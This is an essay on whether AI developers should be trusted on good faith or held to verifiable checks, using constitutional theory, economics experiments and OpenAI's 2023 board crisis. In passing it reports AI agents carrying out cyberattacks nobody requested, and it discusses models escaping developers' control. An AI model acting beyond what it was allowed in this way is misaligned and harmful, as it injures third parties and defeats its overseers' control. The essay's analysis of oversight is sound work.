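# Trust in Leaders or Verifiable Checks: How AI Development Is Governed, and What Nuclear, Financial and Drug Oversight Show

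## What it means to trust a leader and what it means to check one

AI governance is the laws, company rules and working habits that determine who may build powerful AI systems, and on what conditions. Much of it rests with a handful of companies, called frontier developers, that train the most capable models. Their executives choose how fast to build, how long to test and what to release. Outsiders can rely on the executives' good faith, meaning an honest intention to keep a promise or serve a stated purpose without being forced to. They can instead ask for verification or institutional constraints. Verification means that someone other than the company uses evidence to establish whether a claim is true or whether the company has kept a rule. An institutional constraint is a rule or body that limits what a leader can do, whatever the leader wants. Societies have faced the same choice over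 nuclear weapons, banks and medicines, and they have not always settled it the same way.

In AI, the choice between trusting leaders and checking them became a public dispute in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported a slower pace the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the whole shift took nine hours.

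The unity had lasted about a weekend when Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported for the news site Axios on Tuesday that critics had shattered it, because few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had long dismissed the push for regulation as the leading companies' attempt to lock in their lead. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere, and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, welcomed the companies' pledges to let outside reviewers in. But he warned that without independent funding and guaranteed access, the public would not see the reviews as independent,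 "regardless of how well intentioned the arrangements are".

Baker and Nguyen could both believe the promise was sincere and still not want to rely on it. Baker did not accuse Amodei of lying, and Nguyen did not need to.

### Honesty, competence and freedom to act

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They trace it to three qualities that people look for in each other. Ability is skill in a particular field, so a fine analyst may be hopeless with customers. Benevolence is wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit to oneself. Integrity is holding to principles that the other person accepts. Each can be high while the others are low. A mentor of complete integrity may know too little to help anyone's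 career, and a mentor with both skill and integrity may not care enough about a junior colleague for that colleague to confess a mistake safely.

Someone who says they trust the head of an AI company may mean that she is honest and means well, that she is competent, or that she is free to act on her intentions even when shareholders want returns and rivals may ship first. The third depends on her situation and not just on her personal qualities. People easily mistake evidence for one of these for evidence of all three.

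In his essay, Amodei volunteers that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic too. That counts in favour of his honesty, but it also means that Anthropic had let its own models get out of hand, and admitting the failure doesn't repair it.

A check on competence has a similar limit. Suppose outside experts review a company's tests for dangerous capabilities and find nothing to improve. They learn that the company can recognise a dangerous model, but not whether it will tell anyone or whether it will hold the model back when a rival launches.

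Or suppose a lawyer reads the company's charter and finds that no investor can dismiss the chief executive. That leaves him free to keep his promise or break it, and even if he wants to keep it, he may not know how.

In 2026 it was in doubt how free AI companies were to act. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that they could in theory slow down whenever they liked. But competition, a White House anxious to stay ahead of China, and plans by both Anthropic and OpenAI to sell shares to the public all weighed against slowing down. OpenAI said it would hold off on its listing that year while its safety work continued. According to Olson, Anthropic was about to file for a listing that would raise $100 billion and value the company at $2 trillion.

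Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but that his worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since it hasn't delayed his company's public sale of shares. That inference is a little hasty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, argues that a company at the front can pull its rivals towards safer practice, because recruits and customers reward it. Staying at the front costs money, so a leader who believed this would sell shares, as would one who only wanted to be rich.

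### What outsiders cannot see

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, hands a job to another, the agent, who has his own interests and knows more about the work. Suppose a family pays a builder to rewire a house. Once the plaster is on, the family can't see the wiring, so the builder can save money on cable without their noticing. He knows things the family doesn't about how good he is, which they would have liked to know before hiring him, and about what he did behind the wall.

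AI companies are a stranger case because the public did not hire their leaders. Boards and shareholders appoint the chief executive and can reward or dismiss him, but most of the people who would suffer if a powerful system went wrong can do neither. An executive can therefore be a faithful agent for his investors while serving everyone else poorly.

How much people trust a leader is also weak evidence of whether he deserves it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, distinguishes trust, which pollsters can measure, from trustworthiness, which they can't. Untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, because a fraud that anyone can spot fails. She mentions the financier Bernard Madoff, to whom supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions. A frank essay by an executive is weak evidence for the same reason, because a dishonest executive would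 write one too. People can also be wrong to mistrust. O'Neill's example is parents who refused the measles vaccine for their children because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease. A company can likewise be telling the truth about its models and have no way to prove it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company won't publish everything because some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Few people would want the first kind published. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason, and the company that invokes it also profits from the secrecy. In both cases, someone has to examine the unpublished information on the public's behalf.

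Promises about the future are also hard to rely on because circumstances change before it is time to keep them. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because the person who makes it has arranged things so that he can't break it, or would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A borrower makes one by pledging his house against a loan, but not by just saying he'll pay, even if he means it.

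Frontier developers need such commitments from each other too, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Years before the quarrel of 2026, OpenAI asked in its summary of a report on verifiable claims whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices rather than cut corners. A letter on slowing AI that Fortune (2026) reported in July raised the same need for a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Binding all companies at once removes the penalty for going first, which benefits an honest company as much as the public.

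### Who does the checking

An industry can check itself through self-regulation, setting and enforcing its own rules with or without a government body above it. Olson grants that this has worked in plenty of industries but calls its record in technology mixed, citing the "largely toothless" Oversight Board of Meta, Facebook's owner. Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, wants a state-backed version. Congress would authorise a self-regulatory organisation to certify evaluators, set rules and enforce standards, so that evaluators' findings would have some legal backing.

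Any overseer, public or private, can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, even without bribery. Karpf imagines how this would happen to embedded evaluators, the outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. In his illustration, they sit beside the employees, analyse the same data with the same skills, earn a fifth of the pay and eventually apply for a job at the company. If they were paid as much as the employees, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He concludes that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without government enforcement and the threat of heavy fines.

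Olson reports that Sacks uses the word for a different worry, that the big companies will shape the rules to suit themselves and freeze out competitors. In both accounts, the overseer ends up serving those it oversees. Karpf concludes that the state should do more, while Sacks concludes that it should be wary of getting involved. Amodei had answered the charge in August, in a post on X that Fortune (2026) described. He admitted that there were trust issues but rejected the idea that regulation must concentrate power, citing the courts as an institution that spreads it out.

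The separation of powers lets courts check the government that pays them. It divides authority so that the people who make a decision are not the people who review it or can stop it. Where the law holds, a government can't sack a judge for ruling against it. Amodei had suggested METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an embedded evaluator. But the writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, complained that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Whether or not that is fair to METR, it is worth asking of any overseer whether the party under review can end the review.

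### The parts of a working check

A check needs a rule clear enough to tell when someone has broken it, evidence of the breach, an independent observer and a consequence. A speed limit, for example, works when a sign states the limit, a camera records each car's speed, the police rather than the drivers run the camera, and speeding drivers are fined. Drivers soon notice if any of these is missing.

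The promises AI companies made in September 2026 were weakest on the rule they would follow. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that no company had named a model it would delay, or said whether slowing down meant an extra week of testing or six months between generations. Nobody can catch a company breaking a promise that vague. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more specific when he pledged to match Anthropic and give embedded evaluators the access that employees have. When OpenAI signed its first agreements with outside assessors in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, could compare them with the pledge and judge that they fell short. He still welcomed them because no one had forced OpenAI to act, and he allowed that they plausibly met what OpenAI had promised under a separate White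 House accord. But the clearer promise was the one that drew criticism, which gives companies a reason to stay vague.

Clear rules can also be the wrong rules. O'Neill criticizes tick-box systems that lead staff to focus on filling in forms instead of on the patient, and league tables that rank schools by counting exam passes as if every subject were equally hard. An AI company that has to run a test listed in the rules will run it, whether or not the test still detects any problems.

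Amodei sets a fairly demanding standard for evidence. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. That depends on what the company lets them see. Apollo Research, which does this kind of work, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

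Independent evaluation is hard to arrange, even for a company that endorses it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it pays one of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing a client, so the payment need not make it dependent, but Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it. Nguyen proposes that companies disclose what they pay reviewers and on what terms, and that they pay through a grant-making nonprofit.

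That leaves the consequence. O'Neill says accountability works both through penalties, which give people a reason to behave, and through published findings, which help the less expert decide whom to trust. A strong enough penalty can even stand in for trust. Mayer and colleagues note that people cooperate with those they don't trust when some outside control will punish deceit. In his November essay, Amodei writes that whether humans lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. If good faith is the only safeguard, holding it back depends entirely on their being willing. Someone else must have the power to require it, and by November Amodei was proposing principles for legislation.

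Four questions bring out most of the difference between one arrangement and another, whether the people under scrutiny run a bank, a reactor or an AI company:

- Who looks?
- What can they see?
- Who appoints and pays them?
- What follows from a bad finding?

The written terms are usually enough to answer the questions about access and pay. For consequences, the record of enforcement matters more than the written rules, but even that record can be hard to interpret. A penalty that no overseer has ever imposed may be deterring violations perfectly, or everyone may have stopped believing that it will be imposed.

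## The arguments for relying on good faith and for binding constraints

The classic argument for constraints is meant to hold even if most leaders are decent people. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed political writers' maxim that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except his own gain. Hume agreed with the maxim, but admitted it was strange that it should be "true in politics, which is false in fact".

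His explanation was that people behave worse in groups. Someone who acts alone cares what others think of him, which helps keep him honest. A member of a party can count on his own side to approve of anything that helps it, and he soon stops listening to everyone else. Voting makes this worse because an assembly does what its majority wants. If self-interest sways just over half the members, the whole body acts as though nobody in it cared about the public.

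Hume's point about approval, which he made about courts and senates, also applies well to a company. An engineer who would never deceive a friend may defend a rushed release among colleagues convinced that theirs is the responsible company. His point about voting applies less well, because a chief executive can overrule the majority, whether it is reckless or cautious.

Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume. In February 1788, during the debate over ratifying the US Constitution, James Madison explained in *The Federalist 51* how a government might put the idea into practice. (Hamilton also claimed authorship, but the internal evidence points to Madison.) He thought written limits on each branch weren't enough, and that the people in each branch also needed the power to resist the others and a personal motive to use it: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For example,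 a judge who defends her court's authority out of pride still benefits the public.

Madison attached two conditions, which match the earlier questions about who appoints and pays an overseer. The members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and they shouldn't control each other's pay. He made an exception for judges because their work takes unusual qualifications. He would choose them by whatever method finds qualified people, and he expected permanent tenure to end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. AI oversight may need the same exception, because many of the people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. Giving them long, secure terms might protect their independence better than searching for experts with no ties to those companies.

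Madison wrote that the main control on a government is its dependence on the people, and he called binding checks "auxiliary precautions". AI companies do not depend on the public in this way, so they need them more than governments do.

### Succession, ambition and pressure

Trust in a leader, even when well founded, ends when that leader leaves. Hume saw this problem in the British monarchy, where the crown's power always rested with one person, the king or a minister. Because people differ in ambition, ability and courage, the same power could be too great under one person and too small under the next. A chief executive's personal promise has the same weakness. The public may spend years learning that she keeps her word, but the board can then replace her with someone the public doesn't know.

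The way leaders are selected can also favor people who cut corners. Suppose one candidate in ten would cut any corner to win, and is therefore three times as likely to get the job as each of the others. One winner in four will then be a corner-cutter. Some boards may select for caution instead, but a board that wants fast growth is likely to choose someone who promises it.

Hume argued that the private ambitions of an institution's members can keep the institution from seizing power. He imagined Cicero and Tacitus predicting that any part of a government able to swallow up the others would do so. The House of Commons of his day was able to, because it alone granted the crown money and could have demanded a new power in return for each grant. He argued that it held back because many members wanted the offices that the crown handed out. Critics called this influence corruption, and Hume replied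 that some of it was necessary to keep the constitution in balance. His example makes it harder to say that an overseer should always be as independent as possible, although few people today would want AI companies to give jobs to their inspectors.

Honest leaders also come under pressure. An executive may want another month of testing while her investors are impatient and a rival is about to launch. She might settle for three weeks, then two the next time, sincerely believing each time that the concession is reasonable. A binding rule would help her as well as the public, because she could tell the investors she has no choice.

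Small doubts about individual leaders add up quickly. Suppose that five companies could each build a dangerous system, and that each company's leader has a 90% chance of being reliable. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five leaders are reliable is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one is unreliable, and one may be enough to do the damage. The same calculation applies to a single company that has five chief executives in a row.

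Rival leaders are not really independent, because they face the same markets and react to each other's launches. Suppose, as an extreme case, that conditions are calm 80% of the time, and all five leaders are then perfectly reliable. The other 20% of the time they are in a race, and each has a separate 50% chance of behaving well. Each leader is still reliable 90% of the time overall. But the chance that all five are reliable at once is 81%, compared with 59% if they were independent, and the chance that all five fail together is 1 in 160, compared with 1 in 100,000.

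When companies' failures tend to happen together, there are fewer occasions when at least one company is failing. This reduces the risk if any one reckless company can cause the harm. But it also makes careful companies less likely to contain a reckless one, because they may have stopped being careful at the same time.

If an outside check catches nine lapses in ten, each leader's chance of an uncaught lapse falls from 10% to 1%. With five independent leaders, the chance of no uncaught lapse rises to 95%. But the check has to stay reliable when leaders fail. Evaluators who come under the same competitive pressure as the leaders will miss the most lapses when lapses are most common.

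### What a penalty can deter

Penalties give even the purely self-interested a reason to obey. Suppose a company gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 50 if an inspector catches it. A company that cares only about its profit will obey if the chance of being caught is above 20%, because the expected penalty is then larger than the gain. If the inspector also takes back the gain, the threshold drops to about 17%.

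This keeps order without requiring inspectors to watch everyone all the time, so a tax office can deter a good deal of fraud while auditing only some of its taxpayers.

But this calculation holds only if the violator can pay the penalty. If the company has only 30 left to lose, the chance of detection has to reach 33%. If it has only 8, even certain detection won't deter it. A start-up close to bankruptcy may be in that position, and so may an executive who thinks that winning the race will put him beyond the reach of any court. A larger prize has the same effect, because a company that gains 60 by breaking the rule still comes out ahead after paying a penalty of 50.

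The calculation also leaves out harm to others, since the 10 and the 50 count only what the company gains or loses. This omission matters less when a court can order the company to repair the damage afterwards. But if the breach releases a pathogen, or a model that nobody can shut down, the fine comes too late to help. And some people will break the rule anyway, because they misjudge the odds or are convinced they are right.

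If a harm can't be reversed, someone has to prevent it, for example by requiring permission or a second person's approval before anyone acts. This is more burdensome than punishing people afterwards because it also delays the many projects that would have done no harm.

### The case for leaving leaders free

The case for good faith begins with those costs. Technology also moves faster than legislation. Lawmakers may write a rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a company may then produce the same dangerous ability with less. A conscientious leader can respond to the new danger the day she notices it. Lawmakers can avoid some of this by setting a goal instead of a method, for instance by requiring a company to show that a model is safe enough to release and letting it choose how. But then someone has to decide what is safe enough, so discretion moves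 from the developer to whoever judges the evidence.

Emergencies also call for judgment, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly dismissed a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983. But people remember him because he was right, and another officer with the same freedom might have believed the warning. A more careful arrangement gives people more freedom to stop than to go ahead. An AI company could let any senior engineer pause a training run but require two people from different departments to restart it. When waiting is dangerous, as when a security flaw needs fixing within the hour, the rules can let someone act at once and justify it the next day.

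Defenders of discretion add that insiders know most. The people who trained a model know where its tests are weak, and an outsider may not know what to ask for. That is a good reason for insiders to supply the evidence, but not for them to be its only judges, since the same knowledge would help them hide a problem. Checking work can also take less skill than doing it. A patient who can't perform an operation can still compare two surgeons' death rates. This works worst for the dangers that people fear most from AI, because there are no rates to compare for a disaster that has never happened. Overseers of frontier models therefore need expertise of their own.

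Giving evaluators access also creates security risks. Each person who can reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is another person a thief could bribe or hack. The added risk depends on the company's existing practices. If 500 employees already have access, five evaluators increase the number by 1%, and many reviews don't require access to the weights. Companies can also vet evaluators and have them work on company machines. The security objection is strongest against large inspectorates that hold copies of everything.

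Competition gives a careful company a reason not to bind itself, since it may lose customers to a careless rival. Until a rule binds every company, a careful one can promise longer testing on condition that its rivals do the same. Someone else must also check whether rivals are meeting that condition, because a company that judges this alone can drop its promise whenever it likes. Constraints that a company writes for itself generally have this problem.

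The competition argument is also somewhat circular. It assumes that the careful company, once ahead, will use its lead for safety, which people who doubt the company's good faith have no reason to believe.

### The overseer's power

An agency that could inspect every frontier developer and halt any model would be powerful. Its officials would know every company's secrets. They could delay a release to help a friend's firm, and a government that controlled the agency could press companies to build models that flatter the government. In the earlier calculation, such an agency would replace five separate risks with one shared risk. If the agency has a 90% chance of being reliable, there is a 10% chance that an unreliable body has power over the whole industry.

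Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed, and that something must then "oblige it to controul itself". He came closest to discussing an independent overseer when he asked how to protect a minority from an unjust majority. One method is to set up a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this protection precarious, because such a ruler may side with the majority and "may possibly be turned against both parties". He was writing about factions rather than regulators, but an overseer who answers to nobody is also free from good influences as well as bad ones.

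His solution was to divide power again, first between the national government and the states, and then among separate branches within each. He called this "a double security". An AI version might have one body write the rules, several others inspect, and a court hear appeals. Amodei made a similar argument in August when he answered the same charge by saying that courts spread power out. But having more bodies gives more people access to secrets, and a danger can go unaddressed when two agencies each assume the other is dealing with it.

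Madison was also wary of giving the executive an absolute veto over the legislature. He feared that the executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. An overseer whose only power is to close a company would face the same difficulty, since almost no bad finding would seem to justify closure. Smaller powers, such as ordering another test or delaying a release by a month, would probably be used more often and do less harm when officials misused them.

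This objection to oversight supports relying on good faith less than it seems to, because if concentrated power is dangerous in an inspector's hands, it is also dangerous in a chief executive's.

### Whether control drives out good motives

A different worry is that Hume's maxim is self-fulfilling. Many people pay their taxes partly because they feel they should. In a 1997 article, "A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues", the Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued that a state that treats them all as potential cheats weakens that feeling. Economists call this the crowding out of motives. Similarly, an AI safety team that used to look for problems out of conscience might start looking only for those on an inspector's list.

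The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that designers of institutions should start with people who would behave well anyway, rather than build everything around stopping the worst. They should choose these people carefully, support their reasons for behaving well, and hold heavier sanctions in reserve for those who turn out to be knaves. This keeps the constraints that Hume wanted but applies them later. The approach suits settings where an early offence is small enough to survive, so it suits AI less well if the first serious offence could be too damaging to recover from.

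Psychologists and economists have tested crowding out in the laboratory. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on control, which paired strangers as principal and agent. The agent received 120 points and decided how many to give to the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the decision free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal facing such an agent always gets more points by imposing the minimum.

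Most agents instead gave less when the principal controlled them. Under the lowest minimum, controlled agents gave on average about half as much as agents the principal left free. Under the highest minimum, the two groups gave nearly the same. Weak control therefore did the principal more harm than strong control, because it offended the generous agents and got very little out of the selfish ones. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

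Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, later repeated the experiment four times. They largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but found that they were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. FORRT, which tracks whether studies replicate, records the outcome as mixed. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) also describe the evidence from laboratories in different countries as mixed. They suggest that the institutions people live under may affect how they react to control, but say that systematic evidence for this was missing.

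Some evidence comes from real work. Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, introduced a control into an existing job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Performance fell on the difficult tasks but not on the simple ones. If this holds more widely, it is a concern for AI safety, where much of the work is difficult and an inspector can't easily see how hard someone has tried.

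Two features of the laboratory game probably make control look worse than it would be for an AI company. The principal chose to control one particular agent, who could reasonably take it personally. A law that covers every developer implies much less distrust of any one of them. The game also measures average generosity, and the average company's care may matter less than that of the least careful company. Suppose a rule leads a conscientious company to cut its safety effort from 30 to 20 and forces a careless one to raise its own from 0 to 5. Total effort falls, but the rule may still be worth having if a disaster is most likely to start at the careless company.

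### What happened when national leaders died

Economists have also tried to measure how much depends on who is in charge, and whether institutions change that. This is difficult because countries don't change leaders at random. Voters tend to keep a president during a boom, so a comparison of growth before and after an election may pick up the economy's effect on the vote rather than the leader's effect on the economy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which may well be connected to it.

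Jones and Olken found 57 such deaths with enough economic data in records of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Because the death of a bad leader may raise growth and the death of a good one may lower it, they tested whether growth changed by more than usual in either direction. The average change was almost exactly zero, but the changes varied 31% more than they normally would. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five leaders in six, adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

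They also checked whether something else could explain the result. Growth in the year before did not predict when leaders would die, and the effect disappeared when they pretended each death had happened five or six years earlier.

Jones and Olken sorted the countries by a standard index of political regimes and found that the effect came from autocracies. They found clear changes in growth after the deaths of 29 autocrats, but no detectable change after the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. In autocracies, the same difference in quality changed growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was especially strong in autocracies without political parties, and stronger in those without a legislature than in those with one.

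This fits the view that constraints limit what a bad leader can do, but it doesn't prove it. Autocracies and democracies also differ in how they choose leaders and how easily they can remove them, and Jones and Olken say these influences are difficult to tell apart. Their test would also miss the effect of leaders who closely resemble their successors. Such resemblance may be common where the same voters choose both. The sample of 22 deaths is also small. When they classified democracies in other ways, they did find some effects, but only in one of their two tests and only at one timing.

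Evidence about growth also may not apply to catastrophes. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that their data might not have shown one, and the kind of catastrophe people fear from AI would be even rarer.

Their result supports both sides, because constraints that hold back a bad leader can also hold back a good one. They suggest that a democracy might have prevented the disastrous policies of Samora Machel in Mozambique, where the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year during his rule, but might also have delayed Deng Xiaoping's successful reforms in China. A country that could recognise a leader like Deng in advance would have a reason to leave him unconstrained. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate the contributions of individual leaders to growth and found that few were statistically significant.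 They concluded that it is difficult to know which leaders are good for growth even with the growth figures, and anyone choosing the head of an AI company has much less evidence to use.

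## OpenAI: a board with the power to dismiss its chief executive

OpenAI's directors knew far more about their chief executive, Sam Altman, than any outsider could. In November 2023 they decided that they couldn't trust him and used their legal power to dismiss him. Less than five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats.

### A company controlled by a charity

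OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a company that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that.

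The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI printed this warning in a big purple box at the front of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at once, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", offering the public both a legal constraint and its leaders' good faith.

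*Non-profit motives* lists six board members as of November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. The board answered only to itself, and a majority could add or remove directors. Removing Altman took four votes, so the three outsiders needed at least one of his co-founders to join them.

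Altman presented the board's power as a reason for confidence in OpenAI. In a June 2023 interview with Bloomberg, he said that no one person should be trusted with AI and that it was important that the board could fire him.

### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever, the chief scientist, was the co-founder who joined the outsiders. That autumn he compiled about 70 pages of memos for the board, drawing on Slack messages and personnel documents. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reviewed the memos for a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. According to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which summarises the investigation, the first item in one document was "Lying". The allegations against Altman ranged from offering two people the same job to lying about safety protocols.

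Toner had reportedly found an earlier discrepancy of her own. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* gives Farrow's account, in which Altman allegedly told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. If the account is right, she could discover this by checking a record, without having to judge Altman's character.

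On November 17 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman lost the chairmanship and quit as president in protest.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but learned of the dismissal only at the last minute. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said he was "very stunned". Microsoft quickly offered Altman a job, and more than 700 employees, nearly the whole OpenAI staff, signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

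The board was also losing the insiders it had relied on. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Murati moved to rehire Altman, although she later told The New Yorker that she had told the board what she was seeing and stood by it. Altman returned under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a technology executive. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed.

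### Why the legal power failed

Investors and employees had signed agreements that limited what they could claim from OpenAI but did not stop them from leaving. The Fletcher School notes that Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft could defeat the board without one, because it could hire the people who made OpenAI valuable and had the money to keep them working.

The directors had no duty to investors, so in principle they could have let the company collapse for the sake of the mission. This would probably have achieved little, because Altman and most of the staff would have gone on building the same kind of models at Microsoft, where OpenAI's board had no authority and the directors answer to shareholders.

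The board also had evidence that it couldn't easily show to anyone. Farrow and Marantz, interviewed in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, say they found no single piece of conclusive evidence, only an accumulation of small episodes. Staff would have needed longer to judge seventy pages of conflicting messages than, say, one forged document, and publishing the messages would have exposed colleagues who had complained in confidence. So employees had to weigh one vague sentence from the board against their own experience of a leader many of them liked.

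The directors had secured almost no allies before dismissing Altman. Their secrecy probably helped them act before he could organise a defence, but it also meant that no major investor or group of staff was ready to defend them. Madison had warned that written limits on power would not hold unless the people enforcing them had the means to resist, and OpenAI's directors had very little beyond their votes.

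These events can also be read less sympathetically to the board, with the board as the unaccountable power and the staff and investors as the check on it. Four directors removed the head of one of the world's most important companies without explaining themselves to anyone. According to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024), a law firm's review later found that they hadn't let him respond to their concerns and hadn't realised that firing him would destabilise the company. Nobody could appeal against their decision, so if they had been wrong, the only remedy would have been a revolt like the one that took place.

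This is a fair criticism of how the board behaved. The employees knew the company well and could overrule the board, but most had not seen the memos and were in no position to check its evidence. They also had a financial interest in the company's survival, so they would probably have revolted whether the charges were true or false. If the chance of such a letter was 95% when the charges were false and 85% when they were true, someone who began undecided should think it only 53% likely, after seeing the letter, that the charges were false.

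### A review without a published report

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of what had happened and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board.

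OpenAI published a summary of the investigation but no report. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports the findings that the old board acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Both can be true, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, so the summary does not show that the old board was wrong.

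According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the dismissal had come from a breakdown in trust. He added that the old board's concerns had not been about product safety or security. That is hard to reconcile with Toner's reported discovery, because a director who can't rely on what she is told about safety approvals has a safety problem, even if the product turns out to be harmless. Without the report, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers investigated her discovery. Techzine reports that six people involved in the investigation told The New Yorker that it seemed designed to limit transparency.

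The reviewers examined a lot of evidence, but the directors who hired them had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Those directors may have been impartial, though a finding against Altman would have restarted the crisis they had joined to end.

### What is documented, sworn and alleged

The dismissal, the board's statement and the existence of the memos are documented. The memos show what Sutskever believed in 2023, but they don't by themselves prove his accusations.

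Some of the accusations later came up under oath. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's video deposition in the case. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She also testified that he was not always candid with her, undermined her, and set executives against one another.

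Toner and McCauley testified that there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That is weaker evidence than Murati's first-hand account of a specific conversation. Her account is not conclusive either, because Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers and she now runs a competing AI company. But lying under oath is a crime, so her testimony deserves more weight than an interview.

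Altman also testified. When a lawyer asked whether he was honest, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to "yes", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. When asked about former colleagues' statements, he repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony.

The New Yorker investigation rests on more than 100 interviews, but much of it remains allegation. For example, four employees said that a team working on the control of very advanced AI got 1% or 2% of OpenAI's computing power, although the company had promised it 20%. Unlike a dispute about someone's character, this one should be easy to settle, because an auditor could compare the promise with the company's computing records.

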